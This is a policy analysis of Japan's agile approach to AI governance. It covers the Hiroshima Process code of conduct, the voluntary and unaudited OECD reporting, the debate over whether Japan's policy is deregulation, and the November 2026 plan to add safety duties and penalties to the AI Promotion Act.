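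The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) commits Japan to "responsible agile governance". It describes this as a "plan, do, check, act" cycle in the spirit of a "perpetual beta", a product that its makers never treat as finished, which is roughly METI's inner loop. The plan also orders a continuous review of the government's rules, including the Act. This is closer to METI's outer loop, in which people reconsider the goals themselves. But the plan treats Japan's ambition to be the world's "most AI-friendly country" as settled.

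The plan is also meant to supply some of the information that evaluation needs. The Strategy Headquarters is to collect reports of incidents and prompt ministries to check their own rules against them. The government's AI Safety Institute is to hire more technical staff and test powerful models, and there is to be a way to use its results in rules and guidelines. People harmed by AI are to get better advice, and companies are to get help setting up complaints procedures. The plan also calls for officials to use Article 16 "in a more agile manner", which suggests that they had found its early use too slow. These commitments date from July 2026, so it is too early for results.

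Other parts of the government use "agile regulation" in the OECD's narrower sense. One example is the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ時代に対応する規制・制度改革の在り方* (2026), a paper on regulatory reform that draws on the OECD's 2021 recommendation.

The review of the Act may have moved faster than its critics expected. By late November 2026 the government was planning to add penalties, according to Nippon.com's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

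### The Hiroshima Process

Japan promoted agile governance abroad when it chaired the G7. On 30 April 2023 the G7's digital and technology ministers endorsed agile, distributed and multistakeholder governance for emerging technologies. They tied it to the rule of law, due process, democracy, human rights and using opportunities for innovation. They also accepted that members might take different approaches to trustworthy AI, and promised to work towards making those approaches compatible. Their declaration uses METI's vocabulary but does not commit any government to METI's six steps.

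The leaders began the Hiroshima Process at their summit the following month, with the rapid spread of generative AI in mind. On 30 October 2023 they published eleven principles for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. In short, developers should:

1. Find, assess and reduce risks before and during a system's release.
2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish what the system can and can't do, and which uses are appropriate.
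4. Share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on safety and on harm to society.
9. Give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease.
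10. Support international technical standards.
11. Control the data that goes into the system, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

A code of conduct published with the principles gives more detail on each. Under the first, for instance, it recommends that outsiders as well as the developer test systems, and it lists risks to look for, including help with biological weapons and systems that copy themselves. The G7 called both texts living documents and promised to update them in consultation with others. In December 2023 the G7 extended the principles to everyone who works with AI and added a twelfth, on responsible use. Japan's domestic AI Guidelines for Business ask developers of advanced systems to follow the Hiroshima principles.

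The second and fifth principles resemble parts of METI's cycle, since a company that keeps monitoring for misuse and adjusts its policies is doing much of what METI recommends. However, the code does not include setting measurable goals with the people affected or revisiting them when conditions change. The G7's stated intention to revise the code can fairly be called agile, but the code itself is mainly a list of good practices.

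### Reports that nobody checks

When the G7 leaders published the code, they promised tools to monitor how companies apply it. The OECD developed a questionnaire and opened it to companies in February 2025. In it, developers describe how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, inform the public, assign responsibility and respond to incidents. They also answer questions about labelling AI-generated content, safety research and work that benefits society. The OECD publishes the answers online. Taking part is voluntary, and neither the OECD nor the G7 audits the answers or penalises a company that does not do what it described.

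Twenty organisations took part in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part. The scandal over images from xAI's Grok followed less than a year later. Companies that already had safety teams and written policies could fill in the questionnaire with little extra work, so participation is little evidence that the process made anyone more careful.

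The OECD's study of those reports, published that September, found that watermarks and similar tools were still at an early stage in most of the organisations. This is useful information about the seventh principle, and it was available because the companies had answered the same questions. But the companies were describing their own practices. A developer can report that it tests for dangerous capabilities without showing that the tests were any good or that it delayed a release because of them. Real evidence that the code changed conduct would be a safeguard that a company added because of it, confirmed by an outsider. Evidence that it reduced harm would have to come from incidents and from the people affected.

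Critics of the code have a strong case that it lacks verification and enforcement. Most of its duties call for "appropriate" measures, and each company decides what is appropriate. There is some indirect pressure, but only on companies that choose to report. Journalists, customers and employees can hold a company to its published report, and in some countries a false public statement may break consumer or securities law.

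Defenders answer that the G7 could never have enforced a single code. The European Union has a binding AI law, the United States has no comprehensive federal one, and Japan's law has no penalties. A shared set of principles lets these systems coexist, and a company can explain its safeguards once, in terms that officials in each country understand. Countries outside the G7 can also use the principles without copying another government's law.

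This is a good reason to have a common code, but not to leave the answers unchecked. Governments could agree on one questionnaire and leave each country to audit its own companies. How much work companies save also depends on what regulators do with the reports. If a European regulator accepted a Hiroshima report as part of the evidence it requires, the company would avoid duplicate work and have a reason to answer carefully. But the report adds to the company's work if every regulator still requires its own documents.

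## Whether agile governance is deregulation

Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University argues in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025) that Japan's reputation for a "hands-off" approach to AI is a misunderstanding. Whether she is right depends partly on whether deregulation means repealing rules, declining to add them as a technology spreads, or leaving companies to write them.

### Repealing, declining and delegating

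Agile governance involves repealing some rules. One of METI's three aims is to remove legal obstacles to new services, and in its fourth report METI suggests that regulation will become unnecessary wherever companies can be expected to govern themselves well and justify what they do. METI argues that regulation that gets in the way of this should at least change form, and it counts Japan's reform of old inspection and staffing rules as an example. Most of those changes dropped a required method but kept the underlying duty, so the public loses protection only if the new method works less well, for example if a drone misses cracks that an inspector would have found.

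Japan's AI policy before November 2026 was closer to declining to add rules than to repealing them. In April 2024, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* recommended voluntary action, supported by soft law and the minimum necessary hard law. That December, the government's expert panel on AI law concluded that the law should regulate only problems that companies could not be expected to handle voluntarily, Jiji Press reported. Parliament then passed the AI Promotion Act, which contains no penalties. Japan had no general AI law to repeal, but it also added no enforceable safety duties for developers of powerful new systems.

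METI openly proposes the third kind of deregulation, since it wants companies to become rule-makers. In exchange, its full scheme would subject them to strict liability and severe punishment for concealing risks. METI warns that if the law narrows liability too far, companies that neglect safety may gain a market advantage. Japan has so far let companies design their own controls but has not enacted the new liability or punishments. METI's own theory therefore gives good reason to think that Japanese practice, unlike the full scheme, has been deregulatory.

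### How much force guidelines have

Defenders reply that AI companies in Japan already face many binding laws. Yoshinaga points out that high-speed trading firms must register and manage their risks, and that traffic law permits highly automated driving only under certain conditions. But her examples also include changes to copyright and privacy law that made it easier to train AI models. Hiroki Habuka, a former METI official who helped develop agile governance, has distinguished "regulation on AI", which manages risks, from "regulation for AI", which removes obstacles to using it. Yoshinaga's examples include both kinds, so only some of them are evidence against the claim that agile governance is deregulation.

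Existing law also leaves the development and testing of models uncovered, according to one member of a Cabinet Office working group that began reviewing the AI Promotion Act in October 2026. The member observed that industry laws mostly apply close to the point of use, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

Yoshinaga also argues that Japanese companies tend to follow government guidelines even without a legal duty, because they worry about their reputations, about losing government support, and about provoking stricter rules. Leading companies also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which commits them to the result. A guideline can have more than moral force. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, when farmers buy smart equipment with government subsidies, their service contracts must comply with the agriculture ministry's guidelines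 on AI and data. This requirement gives officials power only over suppliers that want subsidised customers.

METI is much less confident about reputation as a deterrent. Its fourth report records a concern in the study group that bad publicity may not deter companies when outsiders know little about their conduct, or when a company is brazen enough to ignore criticism. The effect of publicity also depends on how the media report a case. Officials can influence that effect, but not control it, by choosing when and how to publish their findings.

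According to the same chapter of the report, some in the group considered Japanese fines too low to deter companies. For example, the OECD had criticised Japan's penalties for bribing foreign officials, and in 2023 parliament raised the maximum fine for a company from ¥300 million to ¥1 billion. American courts, by contrast, can fine a company up to twice what it gained or what its victims lost, and penalties worth tens of billions of yen are not unusual there. METI adds that a penalty may come too late if a digital service causes irreversible harm while officials are still deciding what to do.

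If fines are low and reputation is unreliable, much of the pressure on companies must come from the prospect of stricter laws. Companies will take that prospect seriously only if the government sometimes passes such laws. Yoshinaga writes that the Japanese model rests on trust and voluntary compliance, but she too accepts that the government may need stronger measures if these do not ensure responsible conduct.

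There is now some direct evidence that they do not always work. According to 日本時事新聞, the working group wrote in November 2026 that some companies had refused to cooperate with investigations under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. The refusals show that Yoshinaga's account does not hold for some companies, and these may well be the ones that a regulator most needs to reach. The group did not name the companies or say how many there were, so the refusals do not show that most companies ignore the government.

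### Who takes part

Critics also say that companies dominate the discussions in which governments are supposed to hear from everyone. Yoshinaga answers that the commission for the AI Guidelines for Business included academics, lawyers, start-ups and civil society organisations as well as large technology firms.

The bodies that shaped the AI Promotion Act and its review appear less balanced. One group that prepared the Act included someone from an association of consumer advisers, alongside lawyers, academics and people from Fujitsu, NEC and software industry bodies, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). The Cabinet Office recorded sixteen members at the September 2025 meeting of the strategy panel set up after the Act passed, none of them from a consumer or rights organisation. Seven came from companies, five from universities and two from law firms,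 and the other two headed the AI Safety Institute and a centre supporting international AI policy.

The working group reviewing the Act has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. It held a hearing with six AI companies in November 2026. Two of them, Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan, kept their written submissions private.

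The public could comment on the proposals behind the Act. The Cabinet Office received 4,557 comments in about four weeks, 93 per cent of them from individuals. However, the number of comments is weak evidence of their influence. An individual who sends one comment cannot question officials month after month, as a panel member can.

Secrecy makes participation even harder. Another group is revising the list of risks in the AI Guidelines for Business. It met three times between August and October 2026, and its officials withheld their briefing papers from the public each time, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The public could read summaries of the discussions but not the proposals themselves.

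Company influence does not always mean looser rules. At the November hearing, Anthropic Japan called voluntary action by AI developers insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced models. Google asked the government to avoid a rigid approach and pre-release duties. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted any rules to cover foreign companies too, so that domestic firms would not be the only ones bound. The working group's outline later included several company requests, such as protection for trade secrets and consistency with foreign law. Some of these are sensible regardless of who requests them. It is more worrying that the hearing included nobody who would speak mainly for people harmed by AI.

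Critics also worry that "agile" makes a preference for industry sound neutral. In *Japan's Developing Agile Governance*, a 2026 conference paper, Christian Oberlaender of Halle University analysed the text of METI's four *Governance Innovation* reports. He found four shared visions in them: innovation centred on people, regulation that adapts to risk, cooperation between government and business, and alignment with international norms. He concludes that the reports draw on worldwide ideas about trustworthy AI but reframe them to prioritise flexibility, experimentation and industrial competitiveness. He also finds unresolved trade-offs, including between adaptability and legal certainty, but does not accuse Japan of deregulation.

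This supports a modest version of the worry. A government may reasonably value competitiveness, but it should defend that choice openly. The public can infer from the label "agile" how often officials will revise a policy, but not whose interests they will favour when they do.

### The platform and smartphone laws

Japan first regulated digital platforms with an agile law, the platform transparency law, and added prohibitions later. The law relies on disclosures and ministerial reviews, and METI presents it as a way to encourage platforms to run the agile cycle themselves. It covers the app stores of Apple and Google, among others. The minister completed the first annual review of the platforms' conduct in December 2022.

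In June 2024, Japan's parliament passed a separate law on competition in smartphone software. It bars Apple and Google from blocking rival app stores or payment systems, subject to exceptions such as security. The Japan Fair Trade Commission can impose a surcharge of 20 per cent of the relevant sales on a company that breaks the main prohibitions. The law took full effect in December 2025, and Apple opened iPhones in Japan to rival app stores that month.

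The commission's main explanation for the smartphone law was that cases under general competition law took far too long to prove in a market controlled by a few companies. This does not establish that officials thought the transparency reviews had failed or that they had given up on the agile approach. The transparency law remains in force, and the smartphone law has some agile elements, since the companies must report regularly on how they comply.

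The comparison still counts against relying on review alone. Years of disclosure and discussion did not persuade Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones, although the transparency law was not designed to force that change. A company that earns a great deal from a practice has good reason to keep it and explain it at each annual review.

### The November 2026 plan

The working group first met on 28 October 2026, discussed a draft of new powers on 11 November, and produced an outline on 18 November. On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. The government intends to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament.

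As 日本時事新聞 describes the 18 November outline, the plan would apply to an AI service if the AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan use the service to a certain extent. It would cover foreign and Japanese companies on the same terms. The group is considering an exemption for AI whose narrow purpose makes it low-risk. It is also wary of imposing the full duties on a company that only builds another developer's AI into its own product, since the original developer is better placed to make the AI safe.

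The Japanese group has not decided how capable an AI must be. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it, and California's law starts at 10<sup>26</sup>. One member of the group argued that the computing power needed would fall over time, so officials should also measure what a model can do.

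The outline contains five main provisions:

- Companies must take measures to protect people from the specified risks.
- They must report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information.
- The government may recommend safety measures and, if necessary, order them.
- Companies face penalties for failing to report or for disobeying an order.
- The AI Safety Institute receives a larger role.

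The risks in question are the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that causes serious disruption. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying the Japanese news agency Kyodo, companies' obligations would include making their AI refuse questions about how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and stopping it from breaking into other companies' servers.

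The working group calls the penalties "indirect". Suppose a company releases a model with hardly any safeguards, and the model gives a criminal usable instructions for attacking a hospital's computers. This law would not fine the company simply for releasing the model, though victims might be able to sue under other laws. The government would first recommend better safeguards, then order them, and could penalise the company if it still refused. This procedure lets the government penalise companies that ignore officials, but it gives a company less reason to take precautions before the government notices a problem. Members had also raised the possibility of emergency orders and immediate penalties where public safety is at stake.

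The outline left out the size of the penalties. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for disobeying orders, as well as inspections of company premises and up to a year in prison for individuals. If the bill keeps that figure, the maximum fine will be a tenth of the current maximum for a company that bribes foreign officials. Under the EU's law, the maximum for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3 per cent of worldwide sales or €15 million. The doubts about low fines expressed in METI's fourth report would apply here too, at least to the largest developers.

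The plan is also narrow in scope. The working group thinks it would be inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, or to put all AI risks under one law, and it sees no need to change Japan's basic policy of promoting AI. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover unfair rankings of job applicants and sexualised images of real people.

### Loosening and tightening together

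A separate part of the Japanese government is looking for existing duties to remove while new ones are being prepared. The government wants to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to make AI easier to use (Ziegler, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, 2026). The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council has begun discussing obstacles to AI and self-driving vehicles and expects to make recommendations around May 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*, 2026).

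The two projects can be compatible. A country can let hospitals use AI to read scans while requiring the most capable models to refuse requests for help with weapons. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister who opened the working group's first meeting, made a similar point when he said that simply debating whether to strengthen or relax regulation was no longer adequate. Many of the 16,000 rules under review may need only a change of wording, not repeal.

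Supporters can say the amendment shows agile governance working as intended. Parliament included a review clause in the Act, officials tried advising companies, some refused to cooperate, and the government outlined stronger powers about eighteen months after the Act passed. The amendment would also bring Japan closer to METI's model of co-regulation by adding legal minimum goals and outside checks, which the original Act largely lacked.

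Critics can read the same events as an admission that voluntary rules were inadequate, and this weakness was foreseeable. In February 2024, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, the law professor Naoto Ikegai and two colleagues wrote a draft for a ruling-party project team. The draft discussed the case for and against binding rules for the most advanced models and described moves towards such rules abroad. The government therefore had the option of binding rules before it passed a law without penalties. Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai now sit on the working group.

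Both readings are partly right. Voluntary cooperation proved inadequate for some companies, and the government responded. How much credit agile governance deserves remains doubtful. Parliaments amended failing laws long before METI described its cycle, and review clauses are common in Japanese statutes. The working group said it wants new powers because of the refusals, but also because of the laws in California and the EU and growing concern about AI-assisted attacks. To credit the agile method, the government would have to show that its monitoring found the problem earlier, or led to a better remedy, than ordinary lawmaking would have.

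If adding and removing rules both count as agile, almost any change will appear to confirm the theory. The delivery company in the earlier example avoided this problem by setting a collision target before it started. When it missed the target, it had to change the system. Japan's AI policy has no comparable measure for deciding when to tighten the rules.

Officials could set criteria now for judging whether agile governance has failed. For each rule they relax in the coming review, they could record what it protected people from, how they will measure that harm, and what increase would lead them to restore the protection. For the new safety duties, they could measure how quickly companies answer requests for information and how often the AI Safety Institute finds a fault again after a company says it has fixed it. Agile governance would have failed in a case if a measurement passed the agreed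 warning level and nobody revised the rule, or if officials kept lowering the standard so that companies could meet it.

It would also be informative to compare the evidence the government requires to add a protection with the evidence it requires to remove one. In 2024 the government's experts wanted new law only where voluntary action could not be expected to work, which put the burden of proof on people who asked for protection. If the 2027 recommendations require equally good evidence before removing a protection, it will be harder to call the policy deregulation. If officials remove safeguards because companies find them inconvenient, but add them only after serious harm or open defiance, the critics will have the better case, however often the government revises its rules.
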